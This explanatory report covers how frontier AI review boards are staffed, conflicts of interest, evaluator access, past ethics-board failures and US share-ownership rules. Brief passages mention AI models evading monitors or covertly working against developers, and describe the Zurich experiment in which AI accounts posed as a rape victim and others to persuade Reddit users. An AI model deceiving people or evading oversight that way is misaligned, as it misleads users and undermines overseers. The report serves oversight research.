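# Staffing frontier AI review boards: technical expertise and conflicts of interest

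## What a frontier AI review board does and why few people can sit on it

On behalf of someone other than the developer, a frontier AI review board judges whether a proposed AI study, training run or release may go ahead and on what conditions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. For a study, the board considers whether the experiment could harm its participants or anyone else. Before a training run, which uses weeks or months of computing to produce a new model, it judges whether the developer can contain and monitor the result. Before a release, it considers whether the safeguards are good enough for the general public to use the model, or only for selected customers. Its conditions might be further tests, a narrower release or a date for another review. Some boards can forbid a project, while others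 only give advice, which the developer can ignore.

In 2026, several kinds of organizations did parts of this work. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve covered research on human subjects, so it reviews an AI study when people take part as subjects. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test new models. So do private evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how models usually go through a cycle of tests and fixes, after which the developer itself decides whether to release them.

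Legislators have started to bring in outside auditors. The Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have a third party audit their compliance with it every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). A Massachusetts bill would go further by requiring annual compliance audits and, roughly every four months, an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would license "independent verification organisations". An opinion article in Fortune (2026) describes these as outside technical experts who would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds.

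A review board needs a wide range of knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the AI systems a company uses internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the models it sells. Such auditors would need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and independence from commercial and political influence. The paper acknowledges that a single organisation may lack the full range of skills, and suggests subcontracting and consortia. Subcontracting helps less with independence, because most people with these skills acquired them in or around the companies under review.

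### Who the reviewers are

A board can draw its members from five sources:

- salaried staff, whom a government institute or the board itself employs;
- borrowed staff, or secondees, whom another employer lends and usually goes on paying;
- academics, who serve part-time and keep their university posts;
- outside evaluators, who work for organisations that test or audit AI systems;
- lay members, whom a board chooses because they are not specialists in the field.

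*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* sorts the institutions that develop AI tests into governments, governments working with contractors, grant-funded third parties, and AI companies. It weighs the skill and information a test requires against the conflict of interest that arises when a company assesses its own model. The same trade-off between expertise and independence applies when choosing individual board members.

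### The kinds of conflict

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that a reasonable outsider would expect to affect a reviewer's judgement, whether or not it actually does. A rule that deals with one kind of tie may do nothing about another.

Current employment by the company under review is the clearest conflict of interest. Recent employment is harder to judge, because a former employee may feel loyalty to the company or hold a grievance against it. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, and told TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what the company called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they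 believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Both know OpenAI's safety work from the inside, but neither would easily be seen as a disinterested judge of it. Personal ties can also create conflicts. METR disclosed that some people on one of its assessments had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it rents space in a research centre that also hosts such staff.

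A reviewer who owns shares in an AI company has a direct stake in the verdict, because blocking a release can lower the shares' value. AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, so former employees often still have this conflict after they leave. People who never worked at an AI company can now have it too. Anthropic had gone public by November 2026, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) noted, and anyone with a brokerage account can own part of it.

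A reviewer with no personal stake in an AI company may still work for a firm that has one. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, Accenture already had a separate business relationship promoting Anthropic's products to other firms. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the overlap. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* cites Enron, the energy company whose auditor also sold it consulting services, as a warning about financial dependence. It proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments instead.

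Evaluators who refuse money from AI developers still have a conflict of interest if they depend on those developers for access. An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's permission, and will need it again for the next one. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from their employees, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR wrote that the free tokens and its work with nonpublic models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

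A reviewer who would like to join the company next year also has a reason to be agreeable now, which is why Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions between industry and audit work. An outside firm can have a similar conflict if it hopes the company will buy it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is one of four outside assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That is to Goodfire's credit, but another small firm might have wanted the sale.

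A reviewer who works for a competitor has a conflict of interest, because they could gain from a delay or simply from reading the file. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

The hardest ties to classify are ideological and philanthropic. METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and it is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR shares its office building with various AI safety groups. A developer could fairly ask whether reviewers from that setting start out expecting danger. But a belief about AI risk is not by itself a conflict of interest, and excluding everyone with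 a view on the subject would rule out anyone who had thought about it. The concern becomes more concrete when a reviewer's funder or professional circle would reward one verdict over the other.

### How small the pool is

Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of "a few dozens of organizations globally". Most of those with available staff figures are small. METR, perhaps the best known, had 20 employees when TIME visited in March 2024 and about 30 in April 2026. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* put the number at around 35 that August, and CNBC reported fewer than 50 full-time staff in October. These totals include office and policy staff. METR's staff page listed 25 technical staff in November 2026. By comparison, the leading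 AI companies employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. CNBC reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, against total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, though the two sums are not directly comparable because commitments may cover several years. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and still could not fill its posts. In August, Barnes told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger and could already raise the necessary funds, but was held back by the supply of talent, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

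Other evaluators have found it easier to grow. Vals AI, a for-profit company, went from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026. But it builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, and someone who can measure a model's accuracy in a given trade may not know how to judge whether a model has learned during training to evade its monitors. The number of evaluators therefore overstates how many people could sit on a review board.

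*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and how it was tested. It traced every evaluation they cited to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal to the developer. That leaves about 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per card, compared with almost five by the developer's own staff. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly across different developers, and some developers funded organisations that helped to evaluate them.

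The same few philanthropic, corporate and government funders also recurred across the evaluators. Some clustering would be expected in so small a field, but the study found significantly more than if funders had picked evaluators at random. Two board reviewers from separate organisations may therefore depend on the same foundation, and a second opinion may be less independent than it looks.

The study describes itself as preliminary, and its network includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. Its data is also slanted because developers write the system cards and, as Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, choose which results to feature. The study counts evaluations, so it doesn't show how many people worked on each one or for how long. The 68% figure also doesn't describe AI evaluation as a whole. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 developers' release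 reports and 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, and found the companies' own reporting sparse and often superficial. Outsiders can study many of those questions through public products, but the dangers that concern a frontier review board tend to appear in unreleased models, where the developer controls access.

### Why the obvious filters remove the same people

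A board that admitted nobody who has worked for a frontier AI company would exclude many people who learned at those companies how to train and test frontier models. Barnes would be excluded, and so would Miles Brundage, lead author of the auditing proposal above, who advised OpenAI until October 2024. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Brundage then founded a nonprofit that advocates independent audits. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the UK government, told NPR that reviewers must have expertise, "and that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed" with those of the people they review.

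A ban on owning shares mostly excludes the same former employees as the employment rule, because they received shares as pay. Some could sell their shares, but the employment rule would still exclude them. The share ban also excludes some people the employment rule allows, such as a professor who bought Anthropic stock after it went public.

The third filter, a ban on depending on developers for access, mostly affects experts who have never worked for an AI company and own no part of one. People can learn how an unreleased frontier model behaves by working for its developer or by getting the developer's permission to examine it. The employment rule excludes the first group, and the access rule excludes the second. METR's staff, for example, may have no shares in a developer and no salary from one, and still be excluded because they depend on developers for access. A board that applied all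 three rules strictly would be left with academics who work on published models, specialists from neighbouring fields such as nuclear safety or computer security, and lay members. They could ask good questions about procedure but would have trouble telling whether a developer had run the right test on a model they had never used.

METR has not adopted such an absolute rule for its own staff. NPR reports that its new conflict policy balances "required skills and potential bias", which amounts to accepting some conflicts to get people with the necessary expertise. How much conflict a board should accept depends on the kind of tie. A former employee who has sold her shares poses a different problem from an evaluator who needs the company to invite her back.

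### Whether access is the tighter limit

Some people in the field think the shortage of talent matters less than companies' reluctance to let reviewers in, which keeps existing evaluators from doing work they know how to do. Substantial evidence supports this view. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that most third-party evaluations to date have lacked access to developers' live internal systems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that at least 20 are often necessary. A larger staff would not have given SecureBio more days with the model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

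METR's history suggests that outside review depends on access as well as expertise. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had only piloted informal procedures with companies and did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. Some useful checks need very few people. For example, one experienced reviewer could read a developer's safety policy and sit in on the meetings where staff apply it, if the developer agreed. OpenAI's November agreements came later and involved competent assessors, but the terms still limited what they could do. Zvi notes that they got no access to the company's internal chat, could talk only to certain staff, and had no mandate to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

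The argument has weakened a little since the days when companies let in hardly anyone. In October 2026 six METR employees began work inside Anthropic with access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, a large commitment for an organisation of fewer than 50. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, is also sending a team of six, for four months, to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer. METR lists five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. Sending a team the size of Apollo's to each would take 30 specialists for that one risk, more than METR's entire listed technical staff. A legal requirement like the one in Massachusetts, with a new evaluation every four months, could occupy them all year. This estimate is crude, since later rounds might go faster, but it suggests that the two limits are connected, because a four-day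 test needs only a handful of reviewers and each company that grants deeper access adds to the number required.

The pool of qualified people could grow. The Fortune article argues that licensing outside verifiers would create a market and draw engineers into a new profession. Irwin cautions that training people for the work may take longer than many realise, a concern that advocates of outside auditing are also raising. Boards cannot yet hand the task to AI systems either. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is drafting a federal bill on independent verifiers with Representative Don Beyer, told Irwin's publication, *Transformer*, that the bill would include a transition period in which the government does some of the work until there are enough verifiers.

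## How ethics boards handled internet, big-data and AI research they did not understand

Universities faced a version of this shortage well before AI companies did. Their ethics boards consist mostly of generalists, and for two decades researchers have brought them studies of social networks, web traffic, software and chatbots that few members had the training to assess. Some of those studies became scandals after a board had approved them or declined to review them. In the best-known cases, though, the board usually had no jurisdiction over the harm or no power to stop it, and a member who understood the technology could have made a difference only at certain points.

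### What US rules require of an IRB's expertise

Section 46.107 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *IRB membership* (2020), sets the membership rules for IRBs. It is part of the Common Rule, the regulations that many US federal agencies apply to the research on people that they fund or conduct. An IRB must have at least five members with varying backgrounds, whose combined experience and expertise make the board "sufficiently qualified" for its work. They must include at least one member whose main concerns are scientific, one nonscientist, and one person with no tie to the institution.

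The rule names no discipline, so a cardiologist can fill the scientific seat on a board reviewing a study of chatbots. Members' backgrounds have to suit the research "commonly conducted by the institution", so a hospital board that sees mostly drug trials complies even if none of its members could follow a machine-learning protocol. Such a board will be least prepared for the first study of a new kind. A board that regularly reviews research on vulnerable subjects, such as children or prisoners, must consider including someone who has worked with them, but the rule has no similar requirement for unfamiliar methods.

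An IRB that lacks expertise may invite outside experts to help with a review, but those experts cannot vote. A member with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review except to provide information the board requests. The board can therefore question the person who knows most about a method, even if that person has a stake in the study, and leave the decision to others. AI boards could use the same arrangement, since the same person often has both the expertise and a conflict. However, members who don't understand a method will struggle to notice slanted advice, and the conflict rule covers only members, not outside advisers.

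A board's expertise matters only for the studies it has authority to review. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A study without human subjects needs no IRB approval, no matter how dangerous it may be to other people. The rule also generally doesn't cover research that a private company funds itself.

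### The Facebook emotional contagion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotionally positive posts from the News Feeds of one group of users and some negative posts from those of another. The experiment covered 689,003 users, none of whom knew about it. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly less positive ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014, and King, in *Humans in Computing*, describes the heated debate that followed that summer.

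Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had to decide only whether his part in the study needed review. Its IRB concluded that it did not, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and Hancock had worked with the results, without access to identifiable data. The board therefore never considered whether Facebook should have asked for consent or whether the experiment could harm users who were already depressed, though neither question requires much knowledge of computing.

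The problem here was narrow jurisdiction. The journal later noted in an expression of concern that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Cornell's board could perhaps have interpreted its remit more broadly, since the paper's note on contributions credited the academics with helping to design the experiment. But that was a question of regulatory interpretation, and a board full of data scientists would have been no better at answering it.

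### The Encore censorship measurements

In 2015, Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster presented Encore, a tool for detecting internet censorship, at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networking. Website owners could help by adding a short piece of code to a page. The code made each visitor's browser try to fetch a small file, such as an icon, from a site that a government might be blocking, and then reported whether the attempt had worked. Visitors installed nothing, and most did not know this was happening. The researchers collected measurements from more than 88,000 internet addresses in 170 countries.

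A censor monitoring the network would have seen a visitor's computer request a banned site. In a country that punishes people for looking at such sites, the visitor might have been held responsible for a request they never chose to make. The likelihood of this is open to dispute, because ordinary web pages make browsers contact other sites all the time, and the researchers later restricted the tests to a few very popular sites.

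The IRBs at Georgia Tech and Princeton, the researchers' universities, declined to review Encore formally, reasoning that it collected no personally identifiable information and was not human subjects research. This addressed the risk that the researchers might hold private data about people, but not the risk from what the code made a visitor's computer do, which would have been the same if the researchers had stored nothing.

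Jurisdiction and expertise both contributed. Someone who understood web browsers could have explained the risk and argued that sending a request from a stranger's computer is an intervention. The boards might still have replied that the measurements were about networks, not the people using them. The networking specialists on the conference's program committee did recognise the problem, but only after the researchers had taken the measurements. They accepted the paper and attached a statement that they endorsed neither the use of the techniques nor the experiments.

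### The flawed Linux patches

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing infrastructure. Maintainers, some of them volunteers, check each proposed change, or patch, before accepting it. Under false names, Wu and Lu sent them a handful of patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but would also have created a vulnerability. By their own account, they warned the maintainers before anyone added the flawed code to the kernel.

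Wu and Lu had not thought of this as research on people, and they went to their IRB only after others had seen a summary of the paper and objected. The board determined that the project was not human research and gave them a letter of exemption. The researchers said they had studied the patching process, not individuals' behaviour, and had collected no personal information. In April 2021, after more questionable patches arrived from the same research group, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. Kernel developers then had to recheck hundreds of the university's earlier contributions, and Wu and Lu withdrew the paper.

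Missing expertise probably mattered more in this case than in the other three. The board had a reasonable basis for claiming jurisdiction, because the researchers had deceived particular people by email and studied how they responded. But someone unfamiliar with Linux development could easily imagine that the "patching process" is an automated system, when it consists of people reading email. If the researchers had come to it before the experiment, a better-informed board could have protected the maintainers' time and trust. It would still have had trouble with the larger risk, to everyone who runs Linux, because the Common Rule protects research subjects and those users were not subjects. Harm to people who are not research subjects is the main thing a frontier AI board has to consider.

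### The Zurich persuasion experiment

The University of Zurich's ethics committee reviewed the university's Reddit study and identified its main faults in advance. For four months, researchers had AI systems write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The Decoder reported that the systems posted 1,783 comments and that the most successful version, which tailored its arguments to each user, had a success rate of 18%. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Another AI system worked out users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The researchers falsely told that system that the users had given informed consent.

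In 2024, a university's ethics committee reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, a university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025). One of the project's four studies involved chatbots in online forums. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told the participants nothing because they believed that disclosure would make the study unworkable. They later admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments. The university said its committee's recommendations were not legally binding.

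The committee had jurisdiction and understood the essentials, but it lacked authority. Its advice to follow the forum's rules also had a flaw that a more experienced reviewer might have caught. The forum banned AI comments, so an experiment that depended on secrecy could not comply, and the committee was in effect asking for a different study without describing one. A member who knew the field could have suggested an alternative. The moderators pointed out, for instance, that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, without experimenting on the forum's users.

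The moderators also alleged that, during the experiment, the researchers switched from the value-based arguments the committee had considered to personalised ones without going back for approval. If so, the committee never assessed the profiling, which was among the most troubling parts of the study. An AI developer can just as easily change a training run or a safety test after a board has approved it.

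The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, calling its risks "minimal", which is hard to reconcile with the committee's own view. The researchers eventually decided not to publish. The committee said it would adopt a stricter process and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. These changes would help with consent, but the committee's advice would still not be binding.

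### What board members know about computational methods

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how boards usually perform. Surveys and interviews give a broader picture, although most rely on members' own sense of their competence. *Ethics Regulation in Social Computing Research* (Vitak et al., 2017) surveyed staff at US IRBs and found no consensus on which social media studies a board should review. *The Challenges of Big Data for Research Ethics Committees* (Ferretti, Ienca et al., 2021) interviewed members of all seven Swiss cantonal committees, the regional bodies that review health research. It found that members had little experience of big-data studies, lacked sufficient expertise in data science and were unsure how to reduce the risks.

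*Reasoning “Uncharted Territory”* (Sellers, Samuel and Derrick, 2019) reports interviews with 19 committee members from 13 research-intensive British universities. Six had never seen a proposal for social media research. Only five said they used social media personally, and five had used social media data in their research. One described himself as "too old" for social media and wondered whether he was the right person to comment. Some had attended training but still did not feel able to make their own judgements. The researchers had approached 63 people, and those who agreed to talk may not be typical, so the counts are not reliable estimates for British committees as a whole.

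Sellers and colleagues draw on a distinction by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans that is useful for choosing board members. People with *contributory* expertise have done research in a field, while people with *interactional* expertise have not but know its literature well enough to discuss it with those who have. No board can have contributory expertise in everything it reviews, so interactional expertise is a more realistic aim. It may be enough to recognise a weak answer, which would let a board reserve its few specialists for the cases that need them.

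More recent work on AI has found similar problems. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, a June 2026 interview study of health research ethics committees in Tanzania, found gaps in members' technical capacity and AI training. *Exploring perspectives of research ethics committee members*, which covers several countries in sub-Saharan Africa, found a lack of training in data science.

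The overall evidence is less bleak. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 studies from around the world, 21 of which dealt with scientific expertise. Only a minority of those 21 found that boards generally lacked the range of knowledge to do their job. The problems were concentrated in less familiar fields, including data science and new technologies. But the review's literature search dates from February 2022, before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover how boards have handled the many chatbot studies since. Sellers and colleagues also cite a nationwide US survey that tested IRB members and found significant gaps in their knowledge of even basic clinical study designs.

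### Waving studies through and holding them up

Ethics boards that don't understand a study can approve it because they fail to see the harm it would do, or obstruct it even though it is harmless because they mistake unfamiliarity for danger.

Interviews with AI health researchers in *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use* suggest that ethics committees kept to questions they knew how to ask, much as the boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton had done with Encore. The researchers said that committees concentrated on data privacy, and only two recalled a committee asking for information about the AI software. One said that if the data was anonymised, the committee was "quite happy" for the team to apply AI to it. But a diagnostic tool produced from anonymised data can still fail for some groups of patients.

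Many online studies may never reach an ethics board. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an institutional review board or a similar term. Some authors may have had approval without mentioning it, and some studies needed none. Approval does not rule out later ethical objections. The same article describes researchers who reported having ethical approval but retracted their paper after complaints that it had distressed the online community they had studied.

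Evidence for the second mistake comes more from testimony than from counts. *Ethics review of big data research* (Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues, 2021) warns that a committee without the relevant expertise may demand unjustified changes or reject a project outright. Bruce Gordon, who chairs the IRBs at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, describes a milder form in *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise* (Kusterbeck, 2026). He says boards demand extra precautions, such as more monitoring, when a technology such as AI is new, because they do not yet know the risks. They may later find that the precautions were unnecessary and stood in the way of a benefit.

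That caution is defensible when a board can relax it as it learns. It does more harm when the study is itself a safety test, because a delay can leave people using a system whose faults nobody has looked for. Gordon also recalls that his board worried that research during epidemics would need a new review process, and set up a rapid-response IRB. The members then realised that such studies were not fundamentally different from studies of critically ill patients in intensive care. A knowledgeable member can save a board time by recognising when a new kind of study raises familiar problems.

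### Remedies

Boards that lack the expertise to review a study most commonly turn to outside consultants. Gordon points out that a board with an expert on every subject would have 147 members, and he expects boards to call in a specialist when they need one. Some IRBs instead keep a large pool of members and assemble a panel to suit each study. Tumilty and colleagues report that outside experts were helpful where boards used them, but that little is known about how often boards do so. Small boards have the most trouble finding experts, because a board that sees ten protocols a year may not know whom to ask.

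Consultants also come too late to prevent some of the failures above. A board calls one only after it realises that it lacks the knowledge to judge a study, and the boards that turned Encore away and exempted the Linux study had concluded that there was nothing to review. Staff or a single member often decide whether a study falls within a board's remit, and technical knowledge may be most valuable at that stage. An AI review board with only one technical expert might do better to have that person screen incoming proposals than attend only full meetings.

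Checklists and written guidelines are cheaper and make boards more consistent. Ferretti and colleagues recommend precise shared practices for the Swiss committees, along with training. But the right questions are hard to choose. A board that checked only whether a project collects identifiable data would have cleared both Encore and the Linux patches. In a statement on digital research quoted by Sellers and colleagues, the British Sociological Association warns that no standard template can guarantee ethical practice, because each situation is different. A checklist would have to include questions about mechanisms, such as what the system will cause other people's computers to do or who will have to respond to it.

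Others would move the work to specialists. Sellers and colleagues report a proposal by the ethicist Julian Savulescu for committees that serve several regions and have members with the right skills. The Swiss study suggests ad hoc boards for difficult projects. *Artificial intelligence and medical research databases* proposes data access committees, which already decide who may use medical databases and have the relevant technical knowledge, but concedes that they would need to add ethical expertise, both professional and lay. A specialist body also draws on a smaller pool of candidates, which makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid.

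The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health secretary, approved *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* in October 2022. It concluded that much AI research complies with the Common Rule without adequately protecting people. Studies of existing data are often exempt from review. Those that are not exempt would probably count as minimal risk, qualify for a faster review and go ahead without consent. IRBs may count a study's expected benefits to society, but most read the rule as barring them from counting harm to groups, such as the reinforcement of existing bias.

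SACHRP made several recommendations:

- that the secretary re-examine what makes data identifiable, since combining datasets can expose people whose names have been removed;
- that the secretary define public and private information more carefully for an age of social media;
- that the department set up forums on how AI research affects groups, and then issue guidance so that its funding decisions take those benefits and harms into account.

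It also held that building an AI tool for use beyond its original dataset should receive the same oversight as developing a diagnostic test.

None of SACHRP's recommendations concerns who should sit on an IRB. SACHRP addresses expertise with a reading list that includes a one-hour online introduction to AI. The omission of membership matters because a board that may consider harm to groups needs members who can predict it. But SACHRP was right to start with jurisdiction, since adding an expert to Cornell's board would not have given it more to review.

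*Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford University, describes a panel that reviews AI projects for harm to society, which IRBs leave out. Researchers applying to one of the university's AI funding programmes must describe the risks and how they would reduce them, and they get no money until they have completed the process with a panel of faculty from several disciplines. In a survey after the first year, 58% of the researchers who responded said that the process had influenced the design of their project, though this figure does not show whether the panel caught the right problems. Unlike the Zurich committee, the panel had a remit that covered harm to outsiders and control over whether the work could start. That control came from the grant, so the panel would have none over a company that pays for its own research.

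## Equity in private AI companies

Many people with the technical knowledge that a frontier AI review board needs hold equity in a developer, meaning shares or other claims on the company's value. A few years at a successful developer can leave someone with a stake worth far more than a board would ever pay them. If the company is private, they may be unable to sell the stake. US law has detailed rules for such stakes, and the rules are stricter for private shares than for listed ones.

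### The forms a stake takes

Companies grant equity to their staff in several forms:

- Stock options give the holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so they pay off if the shares come to be worth more than that price.
- Restricted stock fully belongs to the employee only after a period of service or some other event, such as a stock market listing.
- Profit units, which OpenAI used for years, entitle the holder to part of the company's future profits.

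People who leave usually keep their vested equity, which is the equity they have already met the conditions for owning, and lose the rest. A declaration form that covers only "shares" could miss options and profit units.

A reviewer who has never worked for a developer can still own part of one through a fund, or be married to a shareholder. A spouse's stake is hard to deal with because the reviewer can't force its sale. If the spouse is a founder or senior executive, the shares may also carry votes, and selling them could change who controls the company. Even after a sale, the reviewer would have a conflict of interest because the spouse would still help lead the company. People who have pledged their shares to charity still own them until the transfer.

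### Why private shares are hard to sell

Shares in private companies don't trade on stock exchanges, and the agreements that come with them usually restrict private sales too. The holder may need the company's consent or have to offer it the shares first. Most employees wait for a tender offer, in which the company or an outside investor offers to buy shares at a set price for a short period. The company decides when to hold one, who can take part and how much each person can sell.

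A stock market listing removes most of these obstacles, though not at once. Existing shareholders usually have to accept a lock-up, a period after the listing, often about six months, when they cannot sell. Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Microsoft have been public for many years. Anthropic listed more recently, so some of its former employees may own shares that have a daily price but that they cannot yet sell.

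Reviewers who can sell their shares should do so before they see any confidential material. A board member who sells shares in a developer after reading that its unreleased model failed safety tests may be committing insider trading.

### Beth Barnes's OpenAI equity

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described in an online comment how hard it was to get rid of her OpenAI equity after leaving the company. OpenAI did not allow her to donate it, put it in a donor-advised fund (an account that holds money for charity) or give it to another employee, and she could sell it only intermittently. In September 2021, because she could not sell, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity she had. She eventually sold all of it to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, and wrote that she would have sold sooner if she could.

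Her account implies that she evaluated AI models for some time while still holding a stake in OpenAI, despite wanting to give it up. A board that required new members to own no AI shares on the day of their appointment would have turned her away. Another board could have appointed her, required her to sell at the first opportunity, and kept her off OpenAI's cases until then.

A company that controls when people can sell their shares has some power over former employees who criticise it. Barnes signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI. She wrote that she had almost certainly never considered that the company could take back her equity or stop her selling it, and that, as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. Someone with more to lose, or with less confidence in the company, might have been more careful about criticising it.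 This is one person's recollection of one company, and developers' terms differ, so a board should ask to see the agreement that governs a candidate's shares.

### When US law disqualifies a shareholder

The main federal rule, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part in certain government matters in which they have a financial interest. It also covers special government employees, who serve no more than 130 days a year. Many members of a federal review board would probably be in this group. The rule does not apply to METR's staff or to boards set up by companies or charities, though these bodies could adopt the same tests.

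The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains how the prohibition works. It applies when three conditions hold:

1. The employee takes part "personally and substantially". Giving advice or making a recommendation can be enough, so members of a board with no power to forbid a release could still break the law.
2. The matter focuses on particular people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. A rule for meat-packing plants qualifies, while a safety rule for all employers does not. By that reasoning, a testing standard for the few frontier AI developers would qualify, as would a decision about one company's model.
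3. The matter would have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest. The size of the gain or loss makes no difference.

A former employee's fixed pension from the company usually passes the third test, because a regulator's decision is unlikely to stop the company paying it, but shares do not, because the decision can change their value.

Section 208 treats the interests of a spouse, minor child or business partner as the employee's own. It does the same for any organisation that the employee works for, helps to run or is negotiating a job with. It does not list unmarried partners, adult children or siblings. A separate rule on impartiality may still require the employee to step aside in such cases, but an AI board writing its own policy would do better to list these relationships.

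Owning shares in a parent company can also create a conflict of interest. According to the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, a matter that affects a subsidiary generally also affects its parent. Someone who owns Alphabet shares would therefore have a financial interest in a review of a model from Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI subsidiary.

### Small holdings and waivers

Federal employees may ignore some small holdings. The 2009 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the limits below, which combine the holdings of the employee, a spouse and minor children. A board that wants to borrow these limits should check the current edition, because they can change. In *67 FR 12443* (2002), the Office of Government Ethics raised the first limit from $5,000 to $15,000.

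| What the employee owns | Largest exempt holding |
|---|---|
| Listed shares in companies that are parties to the matter | $15,000 in total |
| Listed shares in other companies that the matter affects, such as a rival | $25,000 in total, including any shares in the parties |
| Listed shares, when the matter is a general rule | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all those affected |
| Funds that concentrate on the affected industry | $50,000 in total |
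| Diversified mutual funds | No limit |

The exemptions for company shares cover only publicly traded shares. An employee with $14,000 of stock in a listed AI developer can therefore rely on them, but a colleague with $1,000 of stock in a private developer cannot. The regulation's definition of a security doesn't mention stock options, so the exemptions may not cover options on listed shares.

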